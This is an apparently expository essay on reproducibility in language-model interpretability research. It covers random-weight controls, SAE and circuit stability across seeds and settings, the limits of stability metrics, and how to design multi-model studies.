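In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The analysis tested a very large number of locations without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed the significance test by chance.

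Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability has the same problem in a more serious form. They ran 300 film-review sentences through a BERT with random weights, which had learned nothing about language or sentiment. They correlated many components of its activations with whether each sentence was positive or negative, and a number of the correlations were nominally significant. If a researcher runs 600 such tests at the 5% level, about 30 will be significant by chance. A correction for multiple testing would remove this result, as it did for the salmon.

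A correction doesn't remove their other result. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts sentiment from the activations, and it did better than guessing. The effect is real, because even a random network passes on some information about the words it receives. It would probably reappear with other probe seeds and other sentences. But the probe shows only that sentiment can be worked out from the activations, so it would be a mistake to conclude that the network computes sentiment.

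*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects similar findings from other studies. Saliency maps can look just as plausible when the model's weights have been randomised, and researchers have found circuits and apparently meaningful SAE features in random networks. The paper proposes applying the same method to a randomised version of the model and checking whether the result for the trained model is clearly stronger. In its own probing experiments, this comparison eliminated some false discoveries and made other effects much smaller. Researchers can also randomise just one block of layers, or use a partly trained checkpoint, to see which part of the model or stage of training a result depends on.

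Gerasimov and colleagues included such a control in their SAE study. SAEs trained on a random GPT-2 could still get high scores for their automatic descriptions, but very few of their features reappeared with another seed. Repeating the method therefore revealed a problem that the description scores did not. Repetition wouldn't have revealed the problem with the probe on the random BERT, so a researcher needs both the repeat runs and the random-model control.

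### What causes the disagreement

When two runs of a method disagree, the cause may be sampling noise, several equally good explanations, or a poor measure of agreement. These causes need different remedies, and more than one can be present at once.

Using four times as many prompts halves the standard error of an edge's average score, so fewer edges should switch in and out of the circuit. The corresponding test for SAEs is to train them for longer. When Gerasimov and colleagues increased training from 10 million to 10 billion tokens, the share of unstable features fell at first but levelled off at about 8%, so more training would probably not remove the rest.

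If several explanations fit the model equally well, no amount of data will single one out. Statisticians call this non-identifiability. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) demonstrated it in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. The networks, which were not transformers, learned simple logical functions. Several circuits could reproduce the same behaviour, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. For example, a network could compute "A or B, but not both" by combining "A or B" with "not both A and B", or by combining "A without B" with "B without A". Both methods give identical outputs, so observing the outputs can't reveal which one the network uses.

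Looking inside a network doesn't always show which of two mechanisms produces a behaviour, because the network may contain both. If either one is enough, removing one leaves the behaviour intact, and isolating either one reproduces it. Two researchers could therefore each isolate a different mechanism and report a complete circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more targeted interventions, such as removing both mechanisms together. When the observations are too weak to distinguish between explanations, it recommends restricting the kinds of explanation allowed, for example to the smallest ones that fit.

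The Llama circuits for Greater-Than could be an example of non-identifiability, since six of the seven had errors of 19% or 20% even though some of them shared few edges. But the errors might also be similar because circuits of 10 to 28 edges hardly affect the output, in which case the error can't distinguish a good circuit from a bad one. Comparing them with random circuits of the same size would help show which explanation is right. Méloux and colleagues say that the instability they measured is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, because some of it may come from limited data or from the approximation.

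A poor measure can make explanations seem to disagree when they mostly or fully agree, as with the 16-edge circuit inside the 28-edge one, or the two sets of directions for the same space. A researcher can check for this by comparing the effects each explanation predicts for an intervention on the model. If two circuits predict the same effects, their different edge lists may not matter much; otherwise, an experiment can show which one is wrong.

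Consistent results also need scrutiny, because a different circuit may have a similar error. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, one version of EAP-IG found the same one-edge circuit every time the data was resampled, with an error of about 6% on the original data. Another version found a 21-edge circuit that did not include that edge, with an error of 5%.

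## What a reproducible interpretability study would report

An explanation of a fine-tuned model can change when a researcher retrains the model, reruns the interpretability method or runs it on different texts. Her claim determines which of these steps she has to repeat. The requirements below follow from the evidence on seeds, settings and methods, and go further than the published proposals.

| Claim | Repeat | Tune | Release |
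|---|---|---|---|
| This checkpoint uses a certain mechanism | The method, with new seeds and new samples of texts | The method's settings | The checkpoint, the texts and the analysis code |
| This fine-tuning recipe produces the mechanism | The same, on several fine-tuned models | Also the fine-tuning settings | Also every fine-tuned model with its seed, and the training data and code |
| Transformers in general have the mechanism | The same, on several separately pretrained models | The same, for each model | Also the rule for choosing the models |
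| One interpretability method is better than another | Both methods, on the same models and texts | Both methods' settings, with equal budgets | The scores for every model, method run and text |

Releasing the weights matters most for the narrowest claim, one about a single checkpoint. If a researcher reports a negation head in a checkpoint and then deletes it, nobody can check the finding, because retraining gives a different model. With LoRA, releasing every model takes little storage. The 4.7 million parameters that Hu and colleagues trained for GPT-3 take up 9.4 megabytes at 16 bits each, so five such adapters take up less than 50 megabytes.

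The wording of a claim determines what counts as repeating it. Xu pretrained a 51-million-parameter model six times on short stories, changing only the seed, and added a task in which the model had to recall a code word. All six models learned the task, but with different attention heads. In one of them, removing four heads in the first layer cut accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four random heads from that layer had no effect. The claim that these four heads recall the code word is true only of that model, but a broader claim can hold for all six, such as that a small group of heads recalls the word and a given search procedure finds that group in each model.

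### Published stability measures

Most published proposals concern the method and the texts. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues recommend repeating the search on bootstrap resamples of the prompts, then reporting the mean Jaccard index between the resulting circuits and how much their error varies. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if the mean index is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Their own circuits had a mean index of 0.561. They also ask researchers to justify their settings, to disclose when a mechanism appears only under some settings, and to vary the intervention, for instance by changing the amount of noise added to a prompt.

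Resampling can take very little compute, because a program can store every edge's score on every prompt and then resample the stored scores. For 100 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, that is 3.2 million scores. The model has to run again only to measure each new circuit's error.

Barez and colleagues propose three measures that apply to other methods too. For cross-seed agreement, the researcher runs the method with $K$ seeds and averages the similarity between every pair of results:

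$$\frac{1}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}\mathrm{Align}(F_i,F_j)$$

Here $F_i$ is the circuit or set of features found with seed $i$, and Align can be any suitable measure of similarity. For sensitivity to hyperparameters, she computes a result $R$ under each reasonable setting $\omega$ and divides its range by its mean:

$$\frac{\max_\omega R(\omega)-\min_\omega R(\omega)}{\mathrm{mean}_\omega\,R(\omega)}$$

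For paraphrases, she measures the effect $s$ of intervening on the chosen components for several rewordings of a prompt, computes $1-\mathrm{Var}(s)/\mathbb{E}[s^2]$, and averages this over prompts. The result is 1 if rewording never changes the effect, 0.8 if the standard deviation is half the mean, and 0.5 if the two are equal.

Barez and colleagues want researchers to report which findings appear with every seed and which depend on the seed. For SAEs, they also ask for the share of features that never activate and the share that duplicate others. They acknowledge that any threshold for these measures may lack a theoretical basis, and that the full evaluation could take too much compute for large studies.

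The formula for cross-seed agreement varies only the seed of the interpretability method, so researchers could report perfect agreement without retraining the model they are explaining. The paraphrase measure shows whether the chosen components have a steady effect across reworded prompts, but not whether the search would have chosen the same components from those prompts.

The hyperparameter measure, the range divided by the mean, can vary widely for the same data. Méloux and colleagues' seven circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama on Greater-Than had errors of 19%, 20% (five times) and 41%, so the measure is 0.96. If the researcher reports agreement with the full model instead of error, the range is the same but the mean is much higher, and the measure falls to 0.29. If she reports error but drops the setting with the 41% error as unreasonable, the measure is only 0.05, although some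 of the remaining circuits share few edges. She should therefore publish the result for every setting she tried, and compare the circuits themselves as well as their scores.

### Why a fixed threshold can mislead

A Jaccard threshold of 0.8 is much stricter for small circuits than for large ones. If two circuits have $n$ edges each and share all but one, their Jaccard index is $(n-1)/(n+1)$.

| Edges in each circuit | Jaccard index if one edge differs |
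|---|---|
| 3 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.82 |
| 33 | 0.94 |

Méloux and colleagues found circuits with between 3 and 33 edges in the instruction-tuned Llama, depending on the settings. Two 33-edge circuits can differ in three edges and still score 0.83. For three-edge circuits to average above 0.8, roughly three-quarters of the resamples have to give exactly the same circuit, even if the others differ from it in only one edge.

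One remedy is to compare the overlap with what chance would produce. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, do this for the automatic scores that researchers use to judge SAE features. One language model describes a feature after reading texts that activate it, and another scores how well the description predicts where the feature is active. In their Stability Check, a researcher repeats the scoring while varying one thing, by default the random draw of example texts. She then computes the intraclass correlation,

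$$\mathrm{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance between features and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ the variance of one feature's score across repetitions. The scores pass if the ICC is at least 0.5 and the lists of top-scoring features overlap at least twice as much as chance would predict.

On two models, a small Pythia and the 8-billion-parameter Apertus, one common type of score had an ICC of about zero across draws. The ten best features from one draw overlapped with the ten best from another about as much as random lists would. A researcher who picks the top ten for closer study would mostly be picking features that scored well by chance. The average over all 250 or so features was steadier, because chance variation in individual scores largely cancels out. For a comparison of two SAEs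 by their average scores, the choice of texts matters more than the draw. On Pythia, the average for the same type of score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, so both SAEs need to be scored on the same collection.

Both pass marks in the Stability Check also depend on the setting. Suppose a feature's score varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the features' true scores also have a standard deviation of 0.1, the ICC is 0.5, but it rises to 0.9 with the same noise if the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.3. Twice chance can be very easy to reach. Top-ten lists from 250 features can reach it while sharing less than one feature on average. In GPT-2 small, two ten-edge circuits with one edge in common overlap more than 300 times as much as chance predicts.

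Averages of similarity need a chance level too. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should make consistency a standard test for SAEs. They measure it by pairing the features $a_i$ of one SAE with the features $a'_j$ of another, one to one, and averaging the similarities under the best pairing $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|\cos(a_i,a'_{\pi(i)})\big|$$

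With suitable training, TopK SAEs reached an average feature similarity of about 0.80 on language model activations. This average isn't the share of features that reappeared. If half the features matched perfectly and the other half had a similarity of 0.6, the average would be 0.80, but only half would pass Paulo and Belrose's cut-off of 0.7.

Song and colleagues also tested artificial data with 16 known features in eight dimensions. TopK SAEs recovered the features with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for basic SAEs. But by a rough calculation, 16 random directions would score about 0.6, so the basic SAEs did little better than chance. *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025), a study of a model that generates candidate molecules, reports a random baseline for its own SAEs. The average best match between features from different seeds was 0.237, compared with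 0.214 for random dictionaries.

No single threshold works for every circuit and dictionary, so the most useful report lists how often each edge or feature appeared. Readers can then apply their own threshold and check whether the few components a paper discusses are among the stable ones. The researcher also has to say what she is comparing, because a claim about a region of activation space could be reproducible even if a claim about the feature describing it is not. Gerasimov and colleagues found SAE features that did not reappear even though the region they described did.

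### Stable explanations that are wrong

A method that always marks the first word of a review as the most important is perfectly stable but provides no information about the model. Real methods can also be consistently wrong. For instance, edge attribution patching gives the same wrong score on every run when an edge's effect isn't linear.

Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025), in *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, define reliability as similarity to the true explanation. Because the true explanation is rarely available, they measured stability, which they treat as a prerequisite for reliability. On tabular data, popular interpretation methods often gave different explanations after small random changes to the data. The explanations were less stable than the models' predictions, and more accurate models did not have more stable explanations. The study did not cover language models,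 but it gives a reason not to use a good test score in place of a stability check.

A researcher therefore needs separate evidence that an explanation is correct. Barez and colleagues suggest removing the components to see whether the behaviour disappears, keeping only those components to see whether it remains, and checking that other behaviours hardly change. They compare the first two results with those for an equal number of random components. Applying the method to a model with random weights would also catch some explanations that have little to do with what the model learned.

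Requiring explanations to be stable can even favour a worse one. If "dreadful" and "boring" nearly always occur together in the training reviews, one fine-tuned model may rely on the first word and another on the second. A method that gives both models the same ranking will then be wrong about one of them, so a correct method must be unstable across models. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues in general that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. The researcher can give up completeness and report that the model relies on one of the two words, without ranking them.

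### When tuning matters

Untuned hyperparameters matter less if the claim is about one existing checkpoint. A company that wants to know how its classifier reaches decisions has to study the classifier it uses, even if that classifier is badly trained. But testing a claim about what fine-tuning does to a model requires models that have learned the task.

Most of the 25 models that Mosbach and colleagues trained with the default BERT recipe failed to learn RTE. An attribution method would still rank the input words for a failed model, although the model's answers hardly depend on them. Less obvious undertraining is also a problem, because a model whose training stops early may rely on cruder cues than it would after more updates. A researcher could mistake these cues for a property of the architecture or the data.

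She should therefore tune the learning rate and the number of updates on validation accuracy before looking at any explanations. Choosing the settings that give the neatest circuit would bias the study towards the result she hopes for. She also needs to decide in advance how to handle runs that diverge. She might exclude any model that does no better than always giving the most common answer, and report how many she excluded. Her explanation would then apply only to the successful runs.

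A study that compares interpretability methods should also tune those methods equally. LIME, for example, explains a prediction by altering the text many times, and the researcher has to choose how many altered copies to use. In Méloux and colleagues' experiment, changing only the replacement value raised one circuit-discovery method's error from 19% to 41%, so a rival method with an error of 30% would rank better or worse depending on that choice. Both methods should get the same number of tuning trials, or the same computing time if one is much slower, on texts left out of the final comparison.

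The score used to compare the methods also has settings. If it measures how much deleting the highest-ranked words changes the prediction, it may favour a method that also works by deleting words. Repeating the comparison by replacing the words instead of deleting them would show whether the same method still scores best.

Researchers can reuse settings from another model if they check them on the new one. Xu chose a threshold for selecting attention heads on a 410-million-parameter Pythia and then applied it to three larger models. A later sweep of five thresholds on each showed that the original threshold captured at least 94% of the effect of removing the relevant heads. In Pythia 1B, however, it selected three heads, while the full circuit had six. The threshold was good enough to show that a small circuit matters for the task, but a claim about exactly which heads belong to that circuit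 would have been wrong.

### Redesigning a study of one model

In an invented example, a study fine-tunes one transformer on film reviews, with seed 42 and default settings, and ranks several attribution methods by a faithfulness score. The score is how many points the model's confidence drops when the program deletes the ten words that a method ranks highest. The researcher runs each method ten times on the same reviews, and method P beats method Q by an average of 5 points.

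P's lead can vary between fine-tuned models, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{model}}$, and between repeated runs of the methods on the same model, with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{method}}$. With $K$ models and $M$ runs on each, and the reviews held fixed, the variance of the average lead is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{model}}^2}{K}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{method}}^2}{KM}$$

More runs on the same model reduce only the error that comes from the method. If the two standard deviations are 4 and 2 points, the standard errors are as follows.

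| Fine-tuned models | Method runs on each | Method runs in total | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 4.05 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 1.90 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 1.81 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 1.41 |

With one model, the researcher can't see most of this uncertainty. Her ten runs have a standard deviation of 2 points, so she would calculate a standard error of $2/\sqrt{10}=0.63$ and report a lead of nearly eight standard errors. If her claim is about models fine-tuned in this way, the lead is only 1.2 standard errors.

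In the redesigned study, she first tunes the fine-tuning settings and gives each attribution method the same number of trials. She then fine-tunes five models with new seeds, runs each method twice on every model, and averages the two runs. This gives her five independent leads for a t-test, one per model. With only five, the average lead has to exceed 2.78 standard errors, or about 5.3 points, so a lead of 5 would fall just short of significance. A sixth model would lower the threshold to about 4.5 points, and she would need about eight models for an 80% chance of detecting a true 5-point lead.

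Going from one model to five adds four fine-tuning runs but no runs of the attribution methods. If fine-tuning takes an hour and one run of the methods takes six minutes, the computing time rises from two hours to six. Trying eight learning rates beforehand would add another eight hours, more than the extra models. The most efficient number of method runs per model is roughly

$$M=\frac{\sigma_{\text{method}}}{\sigma_{\text{model}}}\sqrt{\frac{c_{\text{train}}}{c_{\text{method}}}}$$

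where $c_{\text{train}}$ and $c_{\text{method}}$ are the costs of fine-tuning a model and of running the methods once. Here it is 1.6, so one or two runs are enough. If fine-tuning took a week, about 20 would be worthwhile, though they still could not replace a second model. Methods with no random steps, such as plain gradients, need only one run per model.

The researcher uses the same reviews for every model so that differences between reviews aren't mistaken for differences between models. *The Attribution Impossibility* shows how much this can matter. It compares feature rankings from 50 models that differed only in their training seed. With a common test set, 23% of feature pairs had an unstable order. In an earlier experiment that used a new split of the data for every seed, 37% did.

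If the reviews are fixed, however, the result applies only to them. To claim that P is better on film reviews in general, she can use Sellam and colleagues' bootstrap, which resamples models and reviews together.

### When only one checkpoint exists

If only one training run of a model is available, the researcher can repeat the method, resample the texts and limit her claim to that checkpoint. In the example, the standard error of 0.63 is correct for the claim that P beats Q on this model and these reviews.

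She can also work out how much models could vary before the result no longer supported a broader claim. With one model and ten runs, a 5-point lead exceeds 1.96 standard errors only if $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ is below about 2.5 points. She can't estimate $\sigma_{\text{model}}$ from one checkpoint, but a reader who has fine-tuned similar models may have an idea of it. Experiments on models released with several seeds would give a rough estimate, though the spread may differ in a larger or differently trained model.

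If the pretrained weights are public and only the fine-tuning data are missing, a researcher can fine-tune several models on similar data to test whether the mechanism tends to appear after such training. If it appears in none of them, the original checkpoint may still have it, since its data or settings could have been different.

### The objection from exploratory research

Researchers who explore a model for the first time can reasonably object to all this. They are looking for things nobody has described yet, and most of their ideas will be wrong. A quick look at one model shows which ideas deserve more work. Fine-tuning eight models to test each idea would use up the budget on failures. A strict stability rule could also suppress real findings, such as Paulo and Belrose's feature for country names in court citations, which was missing from another SAE.

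The objection is a good reason not to require every paper to retrain its model, but it doesn't justify a general claim based on one run. An exploratory paper can narrow its claims without more computing. For example, it can replace "fine-tuning creates a negation head" with "we found a head in this checkpoint that handles negation, and have not looked for it in others". *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* narrows its claims in this way. Only 0.97% of its SAE features had a match above 0.7 in another run, a level that no random pair reached. It recommends restricting claims about individual features to this small reproducible set, and warns that a feature's number can't be used to find it again after retraining.

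A claim narrowed to one checkpoint interests fewer people than a claim about all transformers. Trott considers the view that interpretability is a study of individual cases and so need not be concerned with generalisation. He replies that the field mostly aims at general findings, and quotes earlier researchers who hoped for something like a periodic table of features. Those researchers also accepted that if mechanisms differ from model to model, it would make sense to concentrate on a few models of particular importance to society. A careful explanation of one such checkpoint would be valuable even if no other model worked the same way.

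Some checks are quick enough for exploratory work too. Researchers can use the finished model to resample stored edge scores, draw more random controls or score a feature on a second set of texts, and each check could show within minutes or hours that there is nothing to follow up. They can leave retraining until they want to claim that the training recipe produces the mechanism.
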